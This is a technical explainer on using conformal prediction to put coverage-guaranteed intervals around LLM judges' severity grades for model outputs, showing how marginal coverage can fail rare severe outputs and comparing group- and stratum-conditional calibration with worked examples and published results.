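# Conditional coverage of prediction intervals for rare high-severity model outputs

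## Predicting how severe an output is, with a coverage guarantee

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, produce far more text than people can read. Most of it is harmless, but a small part is dangerous, such as working instructions for a weapon or a reply that encourages someone in a suicidal crisis. Developers and outside evaluators therefore take samples and give each output a severity grade, which is a number or ordered category for how harmful it is. For example, *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) ranks the actions of AI agents on seven levels, while *MHSafeEval* (2026) grades chatbot replies to counselling clients from 1 to 5. Below, the grade to be predicted is the one that a panel of human experts would give.

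Expert panels are slow and expensive, so an automated judge does much of the grading. The judge is a second language model that applies a written rubric to the prompt and output. Judges tend to be better at ranking outputs than at scoring them accurately. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, Anthropic's evaluation tool, compared 11 judge models with human labels on 40 transcripts. The best judge reached a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean the same order as the humans. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested models on chemical and biological misuse and checked their judge against three experts. The rank correlation for harm was 0.63, and the judge's harm scores ran 18.4 points higher than the experts' on a 100-point scale. They use the judge's scores to rank models, but not as measures of absolute risk. Anyone deciding about a single output from the judge's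 grade alone needs to know how far the panel's grade could plausibly be from it.

A prediction interval is a range of severity grades meant to contain the panel's grade at a promised rate, for example 90% of the time. Its main practical use is to decide which outputs people review. An expert reads any output whose interval includes dangerous grades, while outputs whose intervals contain only harmless grades can go unread. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, achieves the promised rate without any assumption about how good the judge is. However, the basic guarantee is an average over all outputs, and severe outputs are rare, so the intervals can meet it even if they often miss the panel's grade on severe outputs.

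### A running example

Suppose a developer has 10,000 outputs from one model, and an expert panel has given each a whole-number grade from 0 to 10. Of these, 9,500 are minor (grades 0 to 3), 450 are serious (4 to 6) and 50 are severe (7 to 10). The developer fixed these ranges, called severity strata, before looking at the data. The judge has graded the same outputs, and its grades can be fractional because the developer averages several runs.

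An output's nonconformity score measures how much a candidate grade differs from the prediction. Here it is the absolute difference between the judge's grade and the panel's. If the judge gives 4.8 and the panel gives 3, the score is 1.8.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The simplest version of the method, split conformal prediction, has four steps. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) presents it in essentially this form.

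1. Hold out a calibration set: n graded outputs that played no part in building the judge.
2. Compute the nonconformity score of each one.
3. Choose the miscoverage level α, the share of intervals that may miss (0.1 for a 90% target). Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". Call this score q.
4. For a new output, try every possible grade in turn. Compute the score the output would have if that were the panel's grade, and keep the grade if the score does not exceed q.

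With the absolute gap as the score, step 4 comes down to the judge's grade plus or minus q.

Developers can easily break step 1 without noticing. They revise a judge's instructions after reading its mistakes, and if those mistakes come from the calibration set, the gaps there will be smaller than the gaps on new outputs and q will be too small. Gupta and colleagues avoided this by revising their judge repeatedly, freezing the design, and only then labelling the 40 transcripts.

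Here are nine invented calibration outputs, sorted by score, with a target of 80%.

| Rank | Judge's grade | Panel's grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 2.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 3.3 | 7 | 3.7 |

The rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so q = 1.8. If the judge gives a new output 4.5, its interval runs from 2.7 to 6.3 and contains the whole grades 3, 4, 5 and 6. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to put conformal intervals around judges' ratings. It proved that trimming an interval to whole grades does not reduce coverage, because the trimmed parts contain no grade that anyone could have assigned.

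Nine scores are too few for some coverage targets. At 95% the rank would be ⌈9.5⌉ = 10, but there is no tenth score. By convention q is then infinite, so the interval is the entire scale from 0 to 10, which always contains the true severity but gives no information about it. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) point out in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* that this happens whenever α is smaller than 1/(n + 1).

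The absolute gap is only one possible score. Pasche and colleagues study floods, where only high values do damage, and they use a one-sided score that gives the interval a ceiling but no lower limit. A one-sided score also suits severity. If the score is the panel's grade minus the judge's, eight of the nine scores in the table are negative, and the eighth smallest is −0.2. An output that the judge grades 4.5 then gets a ceiling of 4.3 instead of 6.3. The ceiling is lower because this judge usually grades too high, and the upper half of the symmetric interval covered cases where the judge grades too low, which seldom happens. The ninth output, a severe one that the judge took for minor, falls outside the interval under either score.

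### Exchangeability

The method makes one assumption about the data, which is that the cases are exchangeable. This means that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

Suppose a developer pools one week's outputs, shuffles them, calibrates on the first 10,000 and treats the next one as the new case. The outputs are exchangeable because the shuffle made every order equally likely. The draws are not independent, since each draw changes what is left in the pool, but the method requires only exchangeability.

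Suppose the developer skips the shuffle and calibrates on the first 10,000 outputs by date, while a new trick for getting round the model's refusals spreads among users. Later outputs then tend to be more severe than earlier ones. This makes a sequence with its worst outputs at the end more probable than the same sequence reversed, so exchangeability fails. It can also fail less visibly, for instance when someone chose which outputs the panel would grade.

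### Why the guarantee holds

If the calibration outputs and the new output are exchangeable, counting ranks is enough to prove that the interval contains the panel's grade with probability at least 1 − α.

If the panel also graded the new output, there would be n + 1 scores. Because the developer fixed the judge beforehand, the same rule produces each score from its output, so exchangeable outputs give exchangeable scores. Assuming for now that there are no ties, the new output's score has each rank with probability 1/(n + 1), and the chance that it is among the k smallest is k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, that chance is at least 1 − α.

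But q is computed from the n calibration scores alone, so we still need to relate it to the new score's rank among all n + 1 scores. If the new score is no larger than q, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so its rank is at most k. If it is larger than q, at least k calibration scores lie below it, so its rank is at least k + 1. The new score is therefore among the k smallest exactly when it is no larger than q, which is exactly when step 4 keeps the panel's grade.

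In the nine-score example, the probability is 8/10, exactly the 80% target. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties can only increase coverage.

The coverage guarantee relies on exchangeability only for the claim that the new score is equally likely to take any rank. If new outputs tend to have larger gaps than the calibration outputs had, the new score is more likely to rank high, and coverage drops below the target.

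The coverage guarantee does not depend on the judge's accuracy, but a bad judge makes the intervals wider. If the judge in the table answered 5 every time, the nine gaps would be 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. The eighth is 4, so every output would get the interval from 1 to 9. Coverage would still be at least 80%, but the intervals would be 8 points wide, compared with 3.6 for the original judge.

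Experiments on ordinary quality ratings show the same trade-off. Sheng and colleagues set a 90% target and tried nine conformal methods on ratings of machine-written summaries and of reasoning. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, one standard method covered 94% of the human ratings for the consistency of summaries, with intervals 1.15 points wide on average. On one set of reasoning problems it covered 95%, but the intervals averaged 3.53 points on a 1-to-5 scale, which made them almost uninformative. A histogram-based method covered just 73% on the same problems. Sheng and colleagues split their data at random, which makes the two halves exchangeable by construction, and they averaged over 30 splits, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the shortfall. More likely, the implementation departed from the procedure, for example by fitting and calibrating on the same ratings or through numerical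 rounding at the interval's ends. Coverage is therefore worth checking on held-out data even where a theorem guarantees it.

The predictor can also combine several judges. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) averages the endpoints of the judges' intervals, giving more reliable judges more weight. The averaged interval has no coverage guarantee, even if each judge's interval had one. Liu restores the guarantee by treating the average as a new predictor and calibrating it again on data set aside for this step.

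The guarantee is for marginal coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true grade, averaged over all outputs and all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. The developer has only one calibration set, and its coverage can differ from that average. For independent draws without ties, Pasche and colleagues give a beta distribution for the coverage that a particular calibration set yields. With nine calibration outputs and an 80% target, the standard deviation is about 12 percentage points, so a real coverage of 65% would not be unusual. With 10,000 outputs and a 90% target, it is about 0.3 points.

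### One output's grade and the rate of severe outputs

A confidence interval, which is easily confused with a prediction interval, is a range for a fixed property of the whole population, such as the share of all the model's outputs that are severe. In the running example, that share is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4% to 0.7%. Many published safety figures are rates like this. Gupta and colleagues, for example, report the proportion of test conversations that score 7 or more out of 10. Such rates help people compare two models, but not decide whether someone needs to read a particular conversation.

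Grading four times as many outputs makes the confidence interval for the rate about half as wide, and with enough graded outputs it shrinks towards a point. The prediction interval's half-width q instead settles at the gap between judge and panel that is exceeded only in the worst tenth of cases. Only a better judge, a better-chosen score or more consistent graders will reduce that gap.

Averages are usually easier to estimate than single values, but when the features of an output vary continuously, predicting the average grade of outputs with exactly the same features does not by itself allow narrower intervals. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any method that covers this average at a 90% rate, whatever the distribution of the data, must also cover the single grade at a 90% rate. Because no two outputs share exactly the same features, the data contain at most one grade for each set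 of features, which is not enough to separate the average from the noise. Narrower intervals require a further assumption, such as that similar outputs have similar average grades.

### Deciding which outputs people review

A coverage guarantee can also bound the probability of a wrong decision. *Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing* (Tan, Rangwala and Maddix, 2026) considers engineering design, where a fast learned model can stand in for a slow simulator. An engineer wants to know whether a quantity such as peak stress exceeds a limit. If the interval around the fast model's prediction lies wholly on one side of the limit, the rule accepts the prediction. Otherwise it runs the simulator. An accepted decision can be wrong only if the true value lies outside the interval, so the probability that the rule skips the simulator and decides wrongly is at most α.

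The same argument applies when an expert panel replaces the simulator. If the limit is grade 7, where the severe stratum begins, and q is 1.8, as in the table, an output the judge grades 4.5 has no grade above 6 in its interval and goes unreviewed. An output the judge grades 9 has only severe grades in its interval, so the developer can block it at once. The panel reviews the outputs the judge grades between 5.2 and 7.8. Narrow intervals matter most near the limit, and Tan and colleagues trained their model to produce them there, which cut simulator runs by 14 to 75% compared with standard conformal prediction at the same coverage target.

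But the bound of α applies to all outputs together. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined a similar rule that releases lung-cancer patients, flags them as urgent or defers them to a doctor. They found that overall coverage can stay near its target even while the rule releases patients who later have the event it was meant to catch. The problem could be even worse in the running example. At a 90% target the rank is 9,001, so 999 of the 10,000 calibration scores may lie above q, and these could include all 50 severe outputs.

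## Coverage on average, in a group and for a single output

A 90% guarantee limits how many intervals miss the panel's grade, but it doesn't determine which ones miss. Someone concerned about severe outputs needs a different guarantee from someone concerned about one product or one particular output. These guarantees differ only in what the probability is conditional on.

X is everything known about an output before the panel grades it (the prompt, the text, the judge's grade), Y is the panel's grade, and C(X) is the prediction interval. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) defines coverage given an event A as P(Y ∈ C(X) | A), for any A with positive probability. Different choices of A give the kinds of coverage that matter here.

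- Marginal coverage has no condition: P(Y ∈ C(X)).
- Group coverage is P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G), where G is a set of outputs that the developer can recognise before grading, such as all actions taken by an agent.
- Stratum coverage is P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y ∈ S), where S is a range of true grades, such as 7 to 10.
- Single-output coverage is P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x), where x is one particular output. (Here the event may have probability zero, which turns out to matter.)

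Suppose the developer in the running example builds 90% intervals for another 10,000 outputs with the same mix of grades, and the panel then grades every output. The outputs are 9,000 chat replies and 1,000 agent actions. The table gives invented counts of the intervals that miss.

| | Minor | Serious | Severe | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat replies | 620 of 8,700 | 140 of 280 | 20 of 20 | 780 of 9,000 |
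| Agent actions | 100 of 800 | 95 of 170 | 25 of 30 | 220 of 1,000 |
| All | 720 of 9,500 | 235 of 450 | 45 of 50 | 1,000 of 10,000 |

Marginal coverage is exactly 90%. Group coverage is 91% for chat replies and 78% for agent actions. Stratum coverage is 92% for minor outputs, 48% for serious ones and 10% for severe ones. High coverage of one kind is not evidence of high coverage of another. For example, chat replies have better group coverage than agent actions, yet the intervals miss every severe chat reply.

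The table does not include single-output coverage, because each output occurs once and gets one grade, which its interval either contains or misses. Single-output coverage is the probability that the interval would contain the grade across all possible calibration sets and panels. If half of all possible panels would give a reply a 3 and the other half a 7, and its interval always runs from 2 to 5, its single-output coverage is 50%.

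### How likely a flagged output is to be severe

People often misread a coverage figure as P(Y ∈ S | C(X) reaches S), the probability that an output is severe given that its interval reaches the severe range. That probability swaps the condition and the event in the coverage figure.

Suppose the developer improves the intervals until they reach the severe range for 45 of the 50 severe outputs, and also for 5% of the other 9,950, or about 498. Of the 543 outputs whose intervals reach the severe range, 45 (8%) are severe. If only 1% of the other outputs had such intervals, the figure would be 31%. Coverage does not limit the share of non-severe outputs whose intervals reach the severe range. If every interval ran from 0 to 10, coverage would be 100%, but every output would be flagged, and a flagged output would be severe 0.5% of the time, the same as with no intervals.

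The outputs without a flag are more reassuring. In the 5% case, 5 of these 9,457 outputs are severe, or about 1 in 1,900, compared with 1 in 200 before any intervals.

### How far coverage of a rare stratum can fall

Let p be the share of outputs that belong to a stratum S. The misses inside the stratum are some of the misses overall, so if overall miscoverage is at most α,

α ≥ P(miss) ≥ P(miss and Y ∈ S) = p × P(miss | Y ∈ S).

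Dividing by p gives the dilution bound, P(miss | Y ∈ S) ≤ α/p. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument for groups, and the same argument works for strata.

With α = 0.1, a stratum that makes up 20% of outputs can have up to half its grades missed. For the severe stratum, p is 0.005, so the bound α/p is 20, which gives no protection because no probability exceeds 1. Missing every severe output would add only 0.5 percentage points to the overall miss rate, and the target allows 10. Serious and severe outputs together make up 5%, so giving every output the same interval, from 0 to 3, would miss all of them and still have 95% marginal coverage.

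The developer could use the bound to choose an α small enough to protect the severe stratum. For 90% coverage there, α has to be 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005, which is a marginal target of 99.95%. With 10,000 calibration outputs, the rank becomes 9,996, so q is the fifth-largest score. Five large errors could then make nearly all the intervals too wide to be useful. If the judge mistook five severe outputs for harmless ones and was off by at least 6 points on each, q would be at least 6, and an output that the judge grades 2 would get an interval covering at least 0 to 8.

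The usual monitoring would not reveal the problem either. If overall coverage is exactly 90% and severe coverage is zero, the remaining outputs have coverage of 90.45%. There are 199 times as many non-severe outputs as severe ones, so coverage 0.45 points above target among the non-severe outputs offsets a 90-point shortfall among the severe ones.

The bound describes the worst case, which rarity alone does not cause. *CHOIR* (Rafe and Das, 2026), a study of injuries in road crashes, gives the condition for groups: as the calibration set grows, a single pooled threshold under-covers exactly those groups whose own 90% quantile of nonconformity scores lies above it. The same holds for strata, so a judge that is as accurate on severe outputs as on minor ones would leave coverage of both at about 90%. If the judge makes larger errors on severe outputs, their coverage falls below 90%, and because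 these outputs are so rare, their errors barely change the pooled threshold.

### Two tests on imbalanced data

Two studies from 2026 measured how close real predictors come to the worst case on two-class problems, where the prediction set contains one label, both or neither.

Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, used four public datasets of molecules. They trained a random forest on half of each dataset, calibrated on a quarter and tested on the rest, with a 90% coverage target and ten random splits. The table compares their results with the lowest coverage the dilution bound permits, 1 − α/p, calculated from their class counts.

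| Dataset | Minority share | Lowest coverage permitted | Minority coverage, pooled threshold | Minority coverage, threshold per class | Labels per set, pooled → per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme inhibition (BACE) | 46% | 78% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 → 1.23 |
| Blood–brain barrier (BBBP) | 23% | 57% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 → 1.26 |
| Cell stress response (Tox21) | 16% | 38% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 → 1.49 |
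| Toxicity in clinical trials (ClinTox) | 8% | 0% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 → 1.75 |

On the stress-response data, nearly all of the allowed misses fell on the minority class, which is almost the worst result arithmetically possible. The clinical-trial figures are based on about 28 toxic compounds per split, so the difference between 94.6% and 90% means little, but a fall to 4.2% is far too large to be noise. The repair also produced large prediction sets on the clinical-trial data, averaging 1.75 labels out of a possible 2, so most sets contained both answers.

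On the blood–brain barrier data, coverage of the minority class varied somewhat with the model and the nonconformity score but stayed well below 90%. A graph neural network covered 63.3% of the class, and a language model pretrained on chemical formulas covered 72.4%. Another nonconformity score raised the random forest's coverage to about 75%.

Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov also say that the imbalance ratio predicts the size of the shortfall. On the blood–brain barrier data they calculate a minority coverage of 63.6%, close to the 64.8% they measured. But they use the measured majority coverage in the calculation, and the minority figure follows by subtraction once the overall and majority figures are known. The imbalance ratio determines only how large the shortfall can be.

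Their most practical finding concerns single-label sets, which a laboratory would act on without running a test. With the pooled threshold, the model gave a single label to 95% of the blood–brain barrier compounds and was right on 89.7% of those. It gave a single label to 84% of the minority compounds but was right on only 58.4% of those. Single-label sets resemble the outputs that a developer leaves unread because their intervals contain only harmless grades.

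Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) ran a broader test in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*. They used 15 public datasets on subjects such as card fraud, loan defaults, breast cancer and oil spills, with minority shares from 0.17% to 30%. They tested each dataset with seven kinds of model, three ways of adjusting the models' probabilities and ten random seeds, for a total of 3,150 runs, all with a 90% target. On average, the pooled threshold covered 30.5% of minority cases, while a separate threshold for each class covered 92.2%. Using separate thresholds also raised the average set size from 1.04 to 1.36 labels and the share of cases that would go to a human reviewer from 12.5% to 38.3%.

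The lowest coverage that Singh and colleagues report is 0.8%, for failures of air-pressure systems in lorries under gradient-boosted models. These failures make up 1.7% of the data, so the lower bound on their coverage was zero. Defaults make up 22.1% of the loan-default data, which gives a lower bound of 55%, and the measured coverage was 57.7%. Coverage close to the lower bound seems to be common when the minority class is harder to predict.

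### Why no method covers every single output

The best guarantee would be 90% single-output coverage for every output, since it would imply 90% group coverage for every group. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data.

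The running example illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose the model produces a reply x once in a billion outputs. The chance that x is among 10,000 calibration outputs is then at most 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that a second world is identical to ours except that every panel gives x a 10. Calibration sets from the two worlds look the same unless they contain x, so the method almost always has to return the same interval for x in both. In the second world, 90% coverage for x means that the interval contains grade 10 at least 90% of the time. In our world, the interval must therefore contain 10 at least 89.999% of the time, even if x is something harmless like a soup recipe.

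The same argument applies to each of the eleven grades from 0 to 10, so the interval for x must contain at least 0.89999 × 11 grades on average, or about 9.9. A method that ignored the judge and returned the whole scale 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise would perform just as well.

Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, state the result for features that vary continuously, where each exact value has probability zero. If the quantity to be predicted is also an unbounded number, the intervals have infinite expected length. Text is discrete, and every possible reply has positive probability, so the theorem does not strictly apply. The problem largely remains, though, because the argument above assumes only that x is very unlikely to appear in the calibration set. Vovk points out that frequent inputs are an exception. If one stock refusal makes up 3% of outputs, the calibration set contains about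 300 copies, and the developer can calibrate on those alone.

Users easily forget the result because the interval does depend on the individual output. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica Hullman cites a medical commentary that presents conformal prediction as a source of personalised uncertainty for each patient. She also warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that conformal methods can only provide marginal coverage.

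A compromise between the two is to require 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least some share δ of all outputs. Barber and colleagues show that this helps little. By the dilution bound, a marginal target of 1 − αδ is enough, but they prove that no distribution-free method can give intervals that are substantially shorter in expectation. For δ = 0.005, that again means 99.95% intervals. The requirement is so demanding because it applies to every large enough group. Roughly speaking, when almost every output is unique, some of these groups consist largely of outputs that the intervals miss, and the method has to guard against them too.

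One remaining option is to assume something about the data, such as that similar outputs have similar distributions of grades. Methods that use this assumption can approach single-output coverage as the calibration set grows, but their guarantee can fail if the assumption is wrong. The other option is to specify in advance the groups that need coverage, which requires no assumption beyond exchangeability.

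### Separate calibration for groups that do not overlap

When each output belongs to exactly one group, the developer can run split conformal prediction once per group, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. In the running example, the threshold is at rank 8,101 for the 9,000 chat replies and rank 901 for the 1,000 agent actions. Suppose the pooled q was 1.8, and the separate values are 1.7 for chat and 2.9 for agents. An output that the judge grades 4.5 then gets an interval from 2.8 to 6.2 if it is a chat reply, and from 1.6 to 7.4 if it is an agent action. Only the agent action goes to the panel, because its interval reaches the severe range.

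The earlier proof also works within a group. If all the outputs are exchangeable, so are the ones in the same group, and the new output's score is equally likely to take any rank among them. Vovk proves the result for any rule that sorts cases into categories, as long as the developer fixes the rule without using the calibration data. Rafe and Das note that even a nonsensical grouping keeps its coverage, though sensible groups give narrower intervals. But if a group has only a few dozen outputs, its threshold is erratic.

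Calibrating each group separately narrows the intervals in groups where the judge is accurate and widens them in groups where it is not, so the average width over all outputs can rise or fall.

### Overlapping groups

Real groups overlap. For example, one output may be an agent action, in German and about chemistry. Treating each combination as its own group leaves almost no data in each, since ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 combinations. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a method for covering every listed group at once without splitting the data.

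They start from another description of the threshold q, as the number θ that minimises a total penalty over the scores. A score s above θ adds (1 − α)(s − θ) to the total, and a score below it adds α(θ − s). With α = 0.1, raising θ by a small amount δ lowers the total by 0.9δ for each score above θ and raises it by 0.1δ for each score below. These changes balance when one score in ten lies above θ, so the total is smallest at the 90% quantile. Finding a quantile this way is called quantile regression.

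Gibbs and colleagues then let the threshold vary from output to output, as the sum of one adjustment for each group the output belongs to. For a German agent action about chemistry, the "German", "agent" and "chemistry" adjustments are added together. The regression chooses all the adjustments at once. Changing the "German" adjustment moves the threshold only for German outputs, so at the minimum the penalties must balance among the German outputs alone, which puts about 90% of their scores at or below their thresholds. The same is true of every other group. Adding a group that contains every output gives a common starting value and also secures marginal coverage.

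The regression must also include the new output, because otherwise its score would not be exchangeable with the others. Its true score is unknown, so for each candidate grade the method adds the score the output would have with that grade, refits the regression, and keeps the grade if the score does not exceed the fitted threshold. With whole-number grades from 0 to 10, this takes eleven regressions per output. Gibbs and colleagues give a faster algorithm for continuous scales.

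For independent draws from one distribution, every group G on a list of m groups then satisfies

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≤ 1 − α + m / ((n + 1) P(X ∈ G)).

The lower limit requires no further assumptions. The upper limit also requires scores without ties, and it shows how far coverage can exceed the target. With five groups, 10,000 calibration outputs and a group that makes up 2% of them, coverage in that group lies between 90% and 92.5%. A randomized version achieves exactly 90%.

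Earlier work left the new output out of the regression, which is simpler and faster. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, coverage under this approach fell noticeably below the target once the number of adjustments reached 5 to 10% of the number of calibration cases, while their own method stayed on target.

The method also shows how the guarantees are related. Single-output coverage is equivalent to the average of f(X) × (covered − 0.9) being zero for every function f, where "covered" is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Restricting f to constants gives marginal coverage, and restricting it to sums of group adjustments gives coverage in each group. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes weighted conditions of this kind as a partial way around the impossibility result. However, these functions depend on X and not on the panel's grade.

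### Four million crashes in Texas

The largest test of separate calibration comes from road safety. Rafe and Das took 4.04 million Texas crashes from 2017 to 2023 and sampled one driver from each. They predicted the driver's injury as recorded by police, on five levels: none, possible, minor, serious and fatal. The guarantee applies to this recorded level, which often differs from medical assessments. They used seven models, ranging from a classical ordered logit (a regression for ordered categories) to a large pretrained model for tabular data. They trained the models on 60% of the records, and used 20% for calibration and 20% for testing.

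Rafe and Das chose four groups before looking at any calibration results: motorcyclists, drivers without a seat belt, drivers on fast rural roads, and everyone else. Even the two smallest groups, motorcyclists and unbelted drivers, had 8,386 and 10,256 calibration records.

With one pooled threshold and a 90% target, all seven models reached about 90% coverage overall, but each covered motorcyclists or unbelted drivers at 86.8% or less. Using a separate threshold for each group brought coverage to between 89.8% and 90.7% for all 28 combinations of model and group. The table shows two of the models, with interval width counted in injury levels.

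| Group | Ordered logit: pooled → separate | Width after | Gradient boosting: pooled → separate | Width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | 90.5% → 90.0% | 1.42 | 94.7% → 90.0% | 3.16 |
| Fast rural roads | 87.4% → 89.9% | 2.03 | 62.4% → 89.8% | 4.65 |
| Motorcyclists | 84.1% → 90.0% | 3.61 | 58.3% → 90.0% | 4.22 |
| No seat belt | 82.2% → 90.0% | 3.77 | 37.4% → 90.2% | 4.58 |

These results are unlikely to be due to a lucky split. Rafe and Das randomly re-split the calibration and test records 200 times, and average coverage stayed between 89.96% and 90.05% in every combination.

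Gradient boosting did so badly under the pooled threshold partly because Rafe and Das trained it to weight rare injury levels as heavily as common ones, as people often do when they care about severe cases. This weighting distorted the model's probabilities, and the pooled threshold then failed the high-risk groups far more than it did with the plain ordered logit. A developer who makes a judge more alert to severe outputs might have the same problem.

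Separate thresholds restored the coverage but could not add information that the models lacked. For motorcyclists and unbelted drivers, the intervals span 3.6 to 4.6 of the five levels, depending on the model. The average width over all drivers hardly changed because these two groups are small. Under gradient boosting, it fell slightly, from 3.41 to 3.36.

Good coverage in the groups that Rafe and Das had named also did not extend to other groups. Still using gradient boosting, they mapped coverage by speed limit and hour of the day. At 3 a.m. on 75-mph roads, the pooled threshold covered 34% of drivers. Using eight groups formed by a clustering algorithm left most of the night-time gap, because the algorithm had no information about the hour. Groups based on speed and time of day raised the figure to 85%, but they lowered coverage at the edges of the time bands, for example from 95% to 78%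 on 30-mph roads at 6 a.m.

The guarantee assumes exchangeable records, so it may not hold in new places or later years. Rafe and Das trained a gradient boosting model on data from 2017–2021, set the four thresholds on data from 2022–2023, and tested on data from 2024 and 2025. Coverage in the groups stayed between 89.2% and 90.9%. Some of the deviations were too large to be explained by chance, but they were small enough not to matter much in practice.

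Coverage was much lower in most new counties. Rafe and Das held out 54 of the 254 counties and applied a single threshold computed from the other 200. Coverage over all the held-out drivers fell only modestly, to 88%, but the median county had 66%, and 42 of the 54 were below 80%. Large urban counties, such as Dallas at 92%, raised the overall figure. In the 29 larger counties, giving more weight to calibration records that resembled the new county's drivers brought coverage to between 87% and 92% and made the intervals 0.43 levels wider. The small rural counties, where coverage was worst, had too few records for this. The county test used the pooled threshold and the model for which that threshold works worst, so part of the loss comes from pooling the groups rather than from the counties being new. How well the four separate thresholds would have worked in new counties is unknown.

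### Grouping by the judge's grade

The Texas intervals have 90% coverage in every group. Rafe and Das also checked whether they warn of severe injuries, counting a record as flagged if its interval reached one of the top two levels, serious or fatal. With separate thresholds and the ordered logit, the intervals failed to flag 65% of the drivers whose recorded injury was serious or fatal. Those drivers were only 1.7% of the test records, so these misses were well within the 10% that the coverage target allows in each group. Gradient boosting gave much wider intervals, which missed only 14% of the severe injuries but flagged 41% of all records. The published counts imply that about 29% of the records flagged by the ordered logit were severe, against 3.5% for gradient boosting.

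Outputs can be grouped by predicted severity, with separate thresholds for those the judge grades minor, serious and severe. The judge's grade is available before the panel's, so this is ordinary group calibration and the guarantee holds. It ensures 90% coverage among outputs that the judge grades severe, but not among severe outputs that the judge grades minor, which are the dangerous mistakes.

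Suppose the judge puts 9,400 of the 10,000 calibration outputs in the minor range, including 20 of the 50 truly severe outputs. The threshold for this group is at rank 8,461, so up to 939 scores can lie above it, and these could include all 20 severe outputs. The dilution bound still applies within the group, with p now about 0.2%. If the intervals missed all 20 but covered 27 of the 30 severe outputs that the judge rated serious or severe, stratum coverage would be 27 out of 50, or 54%.

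Grouping in this way can even do harm. Most outputs that the judge grades as minor are minor, and the judge's errors on them are small, so their separate threshold may drop from the pooled 1.8 to, say, 1.2. An output that the judge grades 2 then has an interval from 0.8 to 3.2. If the panel would grade it 8, this interval is further from the panel's grade than the pooled interval was, and the developer has more reason to leave the output unread.

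Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, found this pattern in image classifiers. When a classifier was wrong, its prediction set missed the true label more often if its confidence was higher. The ideal grouping would combine the classifier's confidence with the rank it gave the true label, but the true label is unknown when the set is built. Kaur and colleagues replaced the rank with a "trust score", which compares an image's distance to training examples of the predicted class with its distance to examples of other classes. This generally made coverage more even across classes and subgroups.

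Disagreement among several judges might also serve as a stand-in for severity. It would help with severe outputs that look unusual to at least one judge, but not with those that look ordinary to all of them. In the blood–brain barrier data, Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov found that the confident mistakes were concentrated among molecules with the simplest structures, such as a bare benzene ring, which are common in both classes. This evidence comes from a single split, but it suggests that the worst misses may have no visible feature to group by. To cover such outputs, the threshold has to depend on the candidate grade that the method is testing, rather than on any of the judge's assessments of the output.

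## Coverage among outputs that prove severe

A developer can set a separate threshold for each severity stratum without knowing in advance whether a new output is severe, because split conformal prediction tests every possible grade in turn and each candidate grade belongs to a known stratum. The developer can therefore test candidate grade 8 against the judge's errors on severe calibration outputs, and candidate grade 2 against its errors on minor ones.

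When the outcomes are categories, this is called label-conditional conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat it as a case of Mondrian conformal prediction, whose groups may depend on an output's features, its true grade or both. *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* (Randahl, Williams and Hegre, 2025) extended it to numerical outcomes by dividing the scale into ranges. The tests on molecules and on 15 imbalanced datasets used the label-conditional method with two strata, setting a separate threshold for each class.

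On the scale from 0 to 10, the procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the strata before looking at the calibration data.
2. Compute the nonconformity score of every calibration output, and sort the scores into strata by the panel's grade.
3. In each stratum S, which has n_S calibration outputs, take the score at rank ⌈(n_S + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold q_S.
4. For a new output, try every grade. Compute the score the output would have with that grade, and keep the grade if the score does not exceed the threshold of the grade's own stratum.
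5. Join the grades kept in all strata into one prediction interval.

The table applies this to the running example with a 90% target, invented thresholds and a new output that the judge grades 3.

| Stratum | Calibration outputs | Rank | Threshold | Grades kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor (0–3) | 9,500 | 8,551 | 1.6 | 2, 3 |
| Serious (4–6) | 450 | 406 | 2.8 | 4, 5 |
| Severe (7–10) | 50 | 46 | 4.5 | 7 |

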